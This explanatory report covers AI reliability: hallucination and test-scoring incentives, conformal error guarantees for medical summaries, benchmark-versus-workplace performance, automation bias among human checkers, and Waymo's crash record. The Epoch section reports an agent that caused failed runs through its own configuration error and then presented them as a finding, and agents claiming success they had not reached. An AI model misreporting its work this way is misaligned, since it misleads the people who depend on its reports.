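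*Why Language Models Hallucinate* explains errors that arise in pre-training by comparing writing true statements with recognising them. If a model were likely to produce true statements and unlikely to produce false ones, its probabilities could be used to tell the two apart. A model whose probabilities cannot separate them must therefore sometimes produce false ones. A network can learn the patterns of spelling, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, and if the date is rare in the training text, the model has little basis for favouring it over the other 364. Errors would therefore occur even if the training text contained no mistakes. In one example from the paper, three popular models were asked for the title of co-author Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the correct title or year.

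A model could still avoid many errors by answering "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. Suppose an exam has 100 questions and gives one point for each correct answer and nothing otherwise. Two models can each answer 60 of the questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first leaves the remaining 40 blank and scores 60, while the second guesses and scores 70 on average, with 30 false answers. A leaderboard ranks the second model higher, and training on the same scores reinforces guessing.

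In a talk about this work, co-author Vempala proposes giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a negative score for an error. The size of the penalty determines how sure a model should be before it answers. If the penalty is t / (1 − t) points and the answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 3 points for a threshold of 75% and 9 points for a threshold of 90%. At 75%, the cautious model in the example still scores 60, while the guesser now scores 70 − 3 × 30 = −20. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold included in a test's instructions, so that a model can adjust its caution to how heavily errors are penalized.

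The rule rewards the right behaviour only if the model can estimate p. A model that is 95% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time will still answer when the threshold is 90%, and will lose an average of 3 points per question. Discrimination on GAIA has not improved, which suggests that estimating p is a real obstacle. Vempala also describes the work as entirely theoretical, so although it shows that current grading rewards guessing, it does not measure how much of any product's error rate comes from grading.

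Stricter tests do not always reward abstaining. IBTimes UK describes a legal benchmark that gives a submission zero if it contains a serious factual error, such as an invented citation. A model can therefore gain by leaving out a doubtful citation. But declining the whole assignment would presumably also score zero, so a model that cannot do the work loses no points by trying.

### Conformal prediction and its need for matched data

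Developers can also use a model's confidence without assuming it is accurate. They compare it with the right answers on a sample of cases, then set a threshold that keeps errors below a chosen rate. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that does this with a mathematical guarantee. In its basic form, the model returns a set of answers, such as several possible diagnoses, and the set includes the right one in at least a chosen share of cases, such as 90%.

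*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of this method to medical summaries written by Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight language model. A second model read each summary sentence five times and rated how well the source document supported it. The system flags a sentence for review if its average rating, from 0 to 1, is at or below a threshold λ. A higher threshold catches more unsupported sentences but also gives clinicians more to check.

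To choose λ, the researchers used documents in which a stronger model, GPT-5, had already labelled the unsupported sentences. Let n be the number of these documents, and m the number in which the system would miss at least one unsupported sentence. The method picks the lowest threshold for which

(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the acceptable share of documents with a miss. With 350 documents and α = 15%, at most 51 documents may contain a miss.

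The guarantee follows from a ranking argument. Every document has a lowest threshold that would catch all of its unsupported sentences. If 99 labelled documents and one new one come from the same population and are ranked by this threshold, the new document is equally likely to be in any position. A λ that is just high enough for the 85 labelled documents with the lowest thresholds will miss an unsupported sentence in the new document only if that document ranks among the top 15, which has a probability of at most 15%. The guarantee holds however badly the rating model performs, although a poor one will flag many more sentences.

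Bedi and colleagues used a related method to find omissions. It shows clinicians source sentences that seem both important and missing from the summary. Each judgement needs a threshold, and the researchers had to choose the two together because adding a second filter after setting the first would hide some sentences already counted as caught in the guarantee.

They tested the system on five collections of documents, with a target of 15% for both kinds of error. They averaged the results over 100 random splits of the documents into calibration and test sets.

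| Source documents | Summaries with a missed unsupported sentence | Summary sentences flagged | Source sentences shown as possible omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor–patient conversations | 12.2% | 13.7% | 29.3% |
| Hospital stays | 12.5% | 13.5% | 62.0% |
| Radiology findings | 5.7% | 24.4% | 26.4% |
| Notes for discharge summaries | 12.8% | 22.6% | 65.7% |
| Biomedical articles | 6.8% | 7.7% | 72.2% |

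All the error rates were below the target. For omissions, the system failed to show an average of between 2.0% and 10.4% of the real ones. But clinicians would sometimes have to check a lot of text. For discharge summaries, they would have to look at an average of 236 source sentences per document, which removes much of the benefit of a summary.

The guarantee is also limited to errors as GPT-5 labelled them, and two clinicians agreed with each other about omissions slightly more than they agreed with GPT-5. On 46 documents that clinicians had annotated, the system flagged 88% of the sentences they considered unsupported. The 15% limit is an average over all documents. If a quarter of a hospital's summaries were complicated, it could meet the limit with misses in 5% of routine summaries and 45% of complicated ones.

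Most importantly, the new documents must resemble the calibration documents. Bedi and colleagues split each collection at random, so the two groups matched. If a hospital used a threshold from another hospital, or replaced the model that writes the summaries, a new document would no longer be equally likely to take any position in the ranking. The researchers therefore recommend recalibrating on local examples in each new setting. At their chosen target, the omission method needs at least 19 labelled documents, and larger samples reduce the amount of text to review.

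A detector of unfamiliar inputs could warn staff that the match no longer held. If it compared source notes, it might notice a new template or unusually long documents, but it would miss a change in the summarising model if the notes stayed the same. Detectors can also fail, as on the robot arm, where one did worse than a rule that always predicted failure. Periodically labelling a fresh sample of summaries is slower, but it measures the error rate directly.

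### Benchmark rank and performance at work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, publishes an index that combines many benchmark results into one score per model. In October 2026 it also compared six models on 11 tasks from its own work, in five areas that included graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had about the same background information as a new employee and one attempt per task, with no human help.

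The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that this does not mean the models could do 65% of the job. The requirements they met may have been the easier ones, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it.

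Long projects often show the same gap between partial and complete success. In a June 2026 test of office projects, Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of individual requirements but met all of them on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable documents. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources, and a busy manager could easily overlook these errors.

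Epoch repeated its comparison in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored highest on Epoch's index. A top rank on the index therefore did not show that a model was ready to take over this work.

Models sometimes failed to recognise their own mistakes. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. In a separate Epoch test, agents tried to discover a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempts achieved at most 15% of the published method's improvement. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and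 Bye (2026) subtitled their summary "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

Epoch's comparison is small, and its tasks come from a single organisation. Each model attempted each task once, so its score may partly reflect the kind of run-to-run variation that Rabanser and colleagues found. The choice of tasks makes the models look worse than they would on the full range of Epoch's work. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

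## Experiments on people who rely on AI advice

Epoch's staff spotted the models' mistakes because they knew the work well and were grading it closely. Many organisations count on similar checks in daily use. A person, often called the human in the loop, sees each output before anyone acts on it and is supposed to catch the errors. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the person corrects, and w the share of correct outputs that the person replaces with something wrong. The share of wrong decisions is then

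e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

The check helps only if the person removes more errors than they add.

### Wrong suggestions on medical images

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical diagnosis, describes an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the researchers had made up, but the radiologists believed a new AI product had produced it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

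| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The two columns would be about the same if the radiologists had judged the images independently of the suggestions and the images were equally hard. The suggestions for the last 40 images were right 70% of the time. At that rate, the table implies that very experienced radiologists were right about 71% of the time, barely more often than the suggestions they were checking, and that inexperienced ones were right about 62% of the time, less often than the suggestions.

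Sánchez cautions that clinical systems make far fewer errors than the one in the experiment and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but not how often it does so at work.

People also overlook what a system fails to flag. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten readers from the British breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI missed was 71% without prompts and 39% with them. Doctors can read an image correctly and still defer to the AI. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists who saw wrong AI estimates changed the patient's management to match them in 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly.

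*Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart recordings that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drug treatment in 10% of cases.

Wrong advice does much less damage when it is rare and experts can check it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI assistance. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and in 12 of those, the pathologist adopted the error and did worse as a result. Assistance greatly improved accuracy overall.

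Results also depend on who takes part in an experiment. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Most of the nine used paid online workers or tasks unlike the participants' own jobs, while the other four all tested experts on realistic tasks.

### Why people stop checking

People learn to check a system when they see it fail. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) confirmed that participants who saw more errors used the AI less. When a system improves, its users see fewer errors and may check it less, which can cancel out much of the improvement. Suppose a model is wrong in 5% of cases and its user catches 80% of the errors, so 1% of decisions are wrong. A new version is wrong in only 1% of cases, but the user expects it to be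 right and catches only 20% of errors. Then 0.8% of decisions are wrong, so a fivefold reduction in the model's errors has reduced wrong decisions by only a fifth.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI.

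Watching a machine that rarely needs help is especially hard. A partially automated car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, studied this with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that volunteers who used Volvo's Pilot Assist for a month were distracted more than 30% of the time while it was on, and were much more likely to check their phones or eat than when driving unassisted. Some became more distracted as they grew used to the system, and others were distracted from the start.

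A separate group of 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. According to The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024), they covered more than 12,000 miles and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the steering wheel. IoT World Today's *Study Finds Drivers Distracted by Automated Technology* reports that the number of warnings rose every week while the number that escalated fell. IIHS thinks fewer warnings escalated because drivers had learned how to silence them, not because they were paying more attention.

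Both studies were small, and drivers chose when to switch the system on. If they did so mainly on easy roads, they might have been more distracted there even without it. Twelve thousand miles is far too few to measure crash rates, though investigators have found inattentive drivers in several Tesla crashes.

### Fluent answers and false confidence

A chatbot can give reasons for a wrong answer as smoothly as for a right one. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had 123 students discuss five reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers told the model which answer to defend. Depending on the student's group, it defended the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions. The students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

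On the last question, the model always argued against the student's own answer, and it was no more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer than for a wrong one. It persuaded 95% of the students it had always advised correctly, but also 61% of those it had always advised wrongly. Across all groups, average confidence in the answer to this question rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

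The students were already unsure of that last question, which made them easier to persuade. Later experiments tested other conditions. In their summary, Jones and colleagues report that participants who received feedback followed a consistently right adviser 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Outside a laboratory, people mostly ask about things they don't know, and may learn the right answer late or never.

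GPT-4.5 had instructions to mislead, so its errors may have been more persuasive than honest mistakes. But people can also be too ready to accept ordinary wrong answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which participants with access to mostly wrong AI advice almost stopped answering "I don't know". When no money was at stake, they answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right, and they felt more confident. Some must have given up correct answers they could have reached alone.

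### Good advice that people fail to use

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to one of three language models or to a control group whose members could use any source and usually chose a search engine. Each person read medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and imagined having the symptoms at home. They then named the conditions that might be responsible and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the right answers in advance.

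When the researchers gave the full scenario directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times these users' odds of naming one. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while their users did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

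The models' replies included a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that the first message was incomplete in 16. Users often failed to pick the right suggestion when the replies contained several. The advice was also inconsistent. When two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one reply advised seeking emergency care and the other advised lying down in a dark room.

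Bean and colleagues ran the trial in 2024 with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and newer models have since overtaken all three. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), six newer models averaged 81.8% on a different set of cases that asked how urgently someone needs care. That test involved no human users, and the 2024 trial suggests that such scores predict little about how well users do. In that trial, models that scored above 80% on exam questions sometimes had users who scored below 20% on the same topics. Even simulated patients played by a language model did much better than real people.

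Professionals can also fail to use good advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In Kenya, experts reviewed 1,000 serious alerts from a language model that checked clinicians' notes (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They judged 92% of the alerts at least mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 19.5% in full.

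Access to a model can also help people a great deal. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model got 77.5% of the main diagnoses right, compared with 32.4% for those without one. These students knew much less than experienced doctors, so they probably lost little by deferring to a good model.

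### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

People can also misjudge whether AI is helping them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR with 16 programmers and 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

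In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) did not find this slowdown again. Ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the real gains were probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part so they wouldn't have to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks for the same reason.

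The earlier misjudgement remains relevant even with faster tools, because staff may still be wrong when their company asks them whether AI helps. Writing code faster also leaves more code to check. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites records from 22,000 developers in which individual gains persisted into May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change grew several times faster than those gains. These records can't establish how much of these increases AI caused.

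### Does relying on AI erode skill?

A human check also becomes weaker if people lose the skill it requires. Sánchez describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight growths during colonoscopy. The study included only examinations that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

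The study was not randomised, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may already have been falling. The drop remained after statistical adjustment, but the adjustment may have missed some of these differences.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted patients with at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

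| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group differed significantly between the periods before and after AI. This is evidence against a large, general loss of skill but does not rule out a smaller one. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The Norwegian study also lacked a control group, and some inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

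### Remedies

Showing people more of an AI's reasoning often makes its advice more persuasive without making its errors easier to spot. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that assessed both photographs and written specifications. Some participants also saw the two separate assessments. These participants followed the AI more when the assessments agreed, although the researchers had set the AI to be right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Seeing the assessments disagree did not change their decisions.

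*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing doctors the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of its biased answers. However, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that found explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem.

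Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, though it takes more effort. Paying participants for correct answers partly restored their willingness to say "I don't know". The evidence on training is weaker. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Deliberate errors in a language model's advice still made their reasoning worse. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the course helped.

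### Can a person make an unreliable system safe?

Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. They may still have done better than people without AI, but the result is evidence against the idea that adding a person always makes a system safer. The formula for wrong decisions shows why adding a person may not improve a good system. If the system is wrong 2% of the time and the person catches half of its errors, the person must wrongly change no more than about 1% of its correct outputs for the two together to do at least as well as the system alone.

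However, some errors do more harm than others. If wrongly overruling the AI means only a second look at a scan, while accepting its error means a missed cancer, having a person check its advice can be worthwhile even when this lowers accuracy. Checks also work better when the person can quickly examine evidence of their own, as radiologists did in a Swedish trial where AI support helped them find more cancers. Sánchez suggests that this is why AI has helped more with finding suspicious spots than with open-ended diagnosis, where checking an answer takes much the same reasoning as producing one. That explanation is untested, and Sánchez recommends measuring how well clinicians perform with and without each system instead of inferring their performance from the system's accuracy.

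## Crash rates of driverless fleets and the mileage needed to prove safety

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to correct its errors. Remote staff can give guidance, but the car does the driving, so evidence of its safety has to come from the fleet's own crash record. Minor crashes are common enough to provide evidence quickly, but deaths are so rare, even with human drivers, that a fleet must drive hundreds of millions of miles before its death count is informative.

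### How many miles a clean record needs

Suppose a fleet has a fatal crash with probability r in each mile. Its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, or about e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5% when rn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. A fleet with no fatal crash in n miles can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that its rate is at most

3 / n

In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads per 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, calculates that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

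Each fatal crash raises the requirement. With k fatal crashes, the upper limit on the rate is m / n, where m solves

Σ e^(−m) mⁱ / i! = 0.05, summed over i = 0, …, k

| Fatal crashes | m | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million |

Small improvements are much harder to prove. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with a true fatality rate 20% below the human rate would need about 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of demonstrating the difference, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. Under the exact method, a fleet that is far safer than human drivers can prove it more easily. If its true rate were 80% below the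 human rate, it would have an 87% chance of passing the test in the table by driving 578 million miles with no more than two fatal crashes.

The death rate from human driving has also changed, falling from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. It was about 1.20 in 2024.

### When the software changes

These calculations treat the fleet as one driver with constant risk. Jang's (2026) paper on insuring driverless cars, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, instead treats every software release as an abrupt change in risk.

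If a company drives 275 million miles without a death, spread evenly over ten software releases, the latest release has only 27.5 million of those miles. That mileage alone shows only that the release's death rate is below 10.9 per 100 million miles, which is ten times the human figure. The pooled record limits the average rate over all ten releases, so it doesn't rule out one bad release among nine good ones.

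Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, pools the miles from all its software releases. Waymo argues that splitting them would leave too few crashes to compare, and that researchers also pool different versions when they study features such as automatic emergency braking. It uses separate checks to decide whether each new release is ready. The fleet drove about 100 million of its 271.3 million miles in the first half of 2026, so recent software has a large effect on the average, but a fault introduced last month would hardly change it.

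### Waymo's record through June 2026

Waymo compares its crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The rates below cover 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The last column is calculated from the published rates and reductions.

| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Waymo crashes, approximately |
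|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 183 |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 3 |

Waymo had three serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected from the benchmark. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction is at least 85%. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% below the benchmark, and those that injured cyclists were 86% below it.

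The largest reductions were in crashes where the car's own driving has the most influence. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers, a reduction of 96%. The reduction in front-to-rear crashes was smaller, at 48%, with 88 crashes compared with 169 expected. A car can avoid running into the vehicle ahead, but it has less control over the driver behind.

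### How the human benchmark is built

The benchmark starts with police crash reports and state estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Waymo then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones.

The Waymo and human crash rates must also count the same thing. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo's figures count its own crashed vehicles, so the human figures must count vehicles too. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles per mile with human crashes per mile would make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous as it should.

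People also fail to report many crashes to the police. Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported, so it counts each reported one as about 1.47 crashes (1 / 0.68). Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The figures for airbags and serious injuries include no such correction, which probably makes them slightly unfavourable to Waymo.

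The comparison still does not adjust for time of day, because the mileage data do not allow it. The human average also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Because it reflects how people actually drive, it is the right comparison for judging whether replacing them reduces harm, but it does not show whether Waymo drives better than a careful, sober person.

Empty cars also complicate the injury figures, because a driverless taxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the severity of crashes across several companies. Someone was hurt in 66% of the crashes with human drivers and 28% of the driverless crashes, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when the car had occupants. Empty cars thus account for about 42% of the gap in severity. They cannot explain Waymo's 82% reduction in airbag crashes, because its airbags deploy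 whether or not anyone is inside.

### What company and outside researchers found

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the peer-reviewed version of this comparison and covers 56.7 million miles. It divides crashes into 11 types and reports the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Its authors work for Waymo. Outsiders can repeat much of the analysis because the crash data come from federally required reports, but the mileage data come from the company.

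The most thorough outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. To account for under-reporting, the researchers read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. This excluded many crashes, such as light scrapes. Waymo had 64 reportable crashes in 50 million miles through 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% interval from 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% below the human rate.

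Their results show how much the choice of benchmark matters. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was 35% lower than the human rate, and its rate of injury crashes was about 76% lower. Waymo's own comparison gives a 90% reduction in injury crashes there. It uses a human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for San Francisco, whereas Teoh and colleagues use about 1.3. The correction for unreported crashes explains part of this difference. Geography probably explains much of the rest, because Teoh and colleagues included Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mainly in the dense city. Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco is lower than the human rate under both methods, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

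Some kinds of crash were too rare for a reliable comparison with human drivers. Waymo had three reportable crashes with cyclists, a slightly higher rate per mile than human drivers, but the 95% interval ranged from 62% below the human rate to more than three times that rate. The later, larger Waymo dataset gives a clearer result, with nine cyclist injury crashes where the benchmark predicts 65.

Insurance claims offer a measure of crashes that doesn't depend on police reports. Jang's paper on insurance summarises a study of 25.3 million miles by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re. Waymo's cars had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, 88% and 92% fewer than for human drivers in the same areas. Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of people's cars does not explain the result.

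Crash descriptions also indicate who hit whom. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. In only one of the 78 did a moving Waymo hit someone in a way that could plausibly make it share the blame. It struck a child near a school in Santa Monica after braking from 17 to 6 miles per hour.

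The companies write the crash descriptions themselves, so they may present their cars favourably. When Jang had a language model read such reports from several companies, it recognised only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle. But when Jang used the recorded contact points instead of the descriptions, driverless cars in the more serious rear-end crashes still struck another vehicle only about one-eighth as often as they were struck. Human drivers strike and are struck equally often.

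### What the record supports on deaths

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare fatal crashes, and does not publish a separate count of them. At least two fatal crashes involving its cars had occurred by June 2026. According to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker*, a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles per hour hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, in San Francisco in January 2025, and a 27-year-old man died. Understanding AI reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, was thrown into the path of another car, and died in hospital.

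Waymo's total for serious injury or death is about three crashes, so probably two or three were fatal. A later death could be missing from this total because Waymo leaves out cases for which it has not yet obtained the police report.

If there had been no fatal crashes in the 271.3 million miles, the upper limit on the fatal crash rate would have been 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the RAND target. With two fatal crashes, the observed rate is 0.74 and the upper limit is 2.3. With three, the observed rate is 1.1 and the upper limit is 2.9.

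The national figure of 1.09 is a poor comparison, though, because it counts deaths instead of vehicles in fatal crashes, and includes freeways and rural roads. Teoh and colleagues collected data that allow a closer comparison. Human drivers in four of Waymo's urban areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles off the freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would be involved in about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven. A fleet with the same underlying rate would be involved in two or fewer about 6% of the time, and three or fewer about 15% of the time.

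The record therefore points towards fewer fatal crashes, but does not reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. It also does not justify applying the 95% reduction in serious crashes to deaths. If fatal crashes had fallen that much, the expected number would be about 0.3, and two or more would be surprising.

The Waymo was hit from behind in both known cases, but excluding them for that reason would be fair only if the comparison also excluded every human driver who was hit without being at fault. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list, the safety engineer Phil Koopman lists this kind of mismatch among the threats to arguments based on mileage. Waymo avoids it in its main figures by including crashes regardless of fault for both its cars and human drivers.

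Simulation offers indirect evidence of safety. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This suggests the software could prevent many deaths, but Waymo ran the test itself, and reconstructing crashes that people caused cannot reveal new types of fatal crash that only the software would cause.

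### Why city streets say little about freeways

A fleet's low average crash rate can hide a high rate on some roads, just as the pedestrian detector's average hid its failures at night. If a fleet matched Waymo's injury-crash rate on city streets but had ten times that rate on freeways, and drove 2% of its miles on freeways, its overall rate would still be 79% below the human benchmark for city streets. Detecting the problem would require counting freeway crashes and miles separately.

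Waymo leaves freeways out of its published comparison because it has too few freeway miles. A million freeway miles without an injury crash would show only that the injury crash rate is below three per million miles.

Stopping when unsure usually delays other drivers by a few seconds on a quiet street, but it can be dangerous on a freeway. Understanding AI reports that in October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane just past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Other vehicles went around it for more than two minutes, until an SUV trying to do the same hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two passengers complained of back pain.

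This crash would not count against Waymo even in a comparison that included freeways, because nothing touched the Waymo and the company counts only crashes with contact. The same rule applies to human drivers in police data, so it is consistent, but it leaves out harm that a badly placed car causes to others. Unusual conditions on ordinary streets pose the same difficulty as freeways, and Waymo had recalls over construction zones and flooded roads despite its low average crash rate.

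One company's good safety record does not show that another company's software is safe either. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source driving system, Autoware.Universe, in simulation. To avoid simulating billions of uneventful miles, they made the surrounding traffic behave dangerously more often than real traffic does, then corrected the statistics for this. The system crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The method can find unsafe software before it reaches the road, but the accuracy of its estimates depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is.

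### Tesla's comparisons and their baseline

Tesla reports how far its customers drive between collisions while using its driver-assistance software, and compares this with averages for ordinary driving. The figures cover many miles, but they measure the software and driver together, because a person supervises the car and can take over. Safe Self Drive's *Robotaxi safety crash data 2026* (2026) warns against treating such systems as equivalent to driverless taxis with a limited service area.

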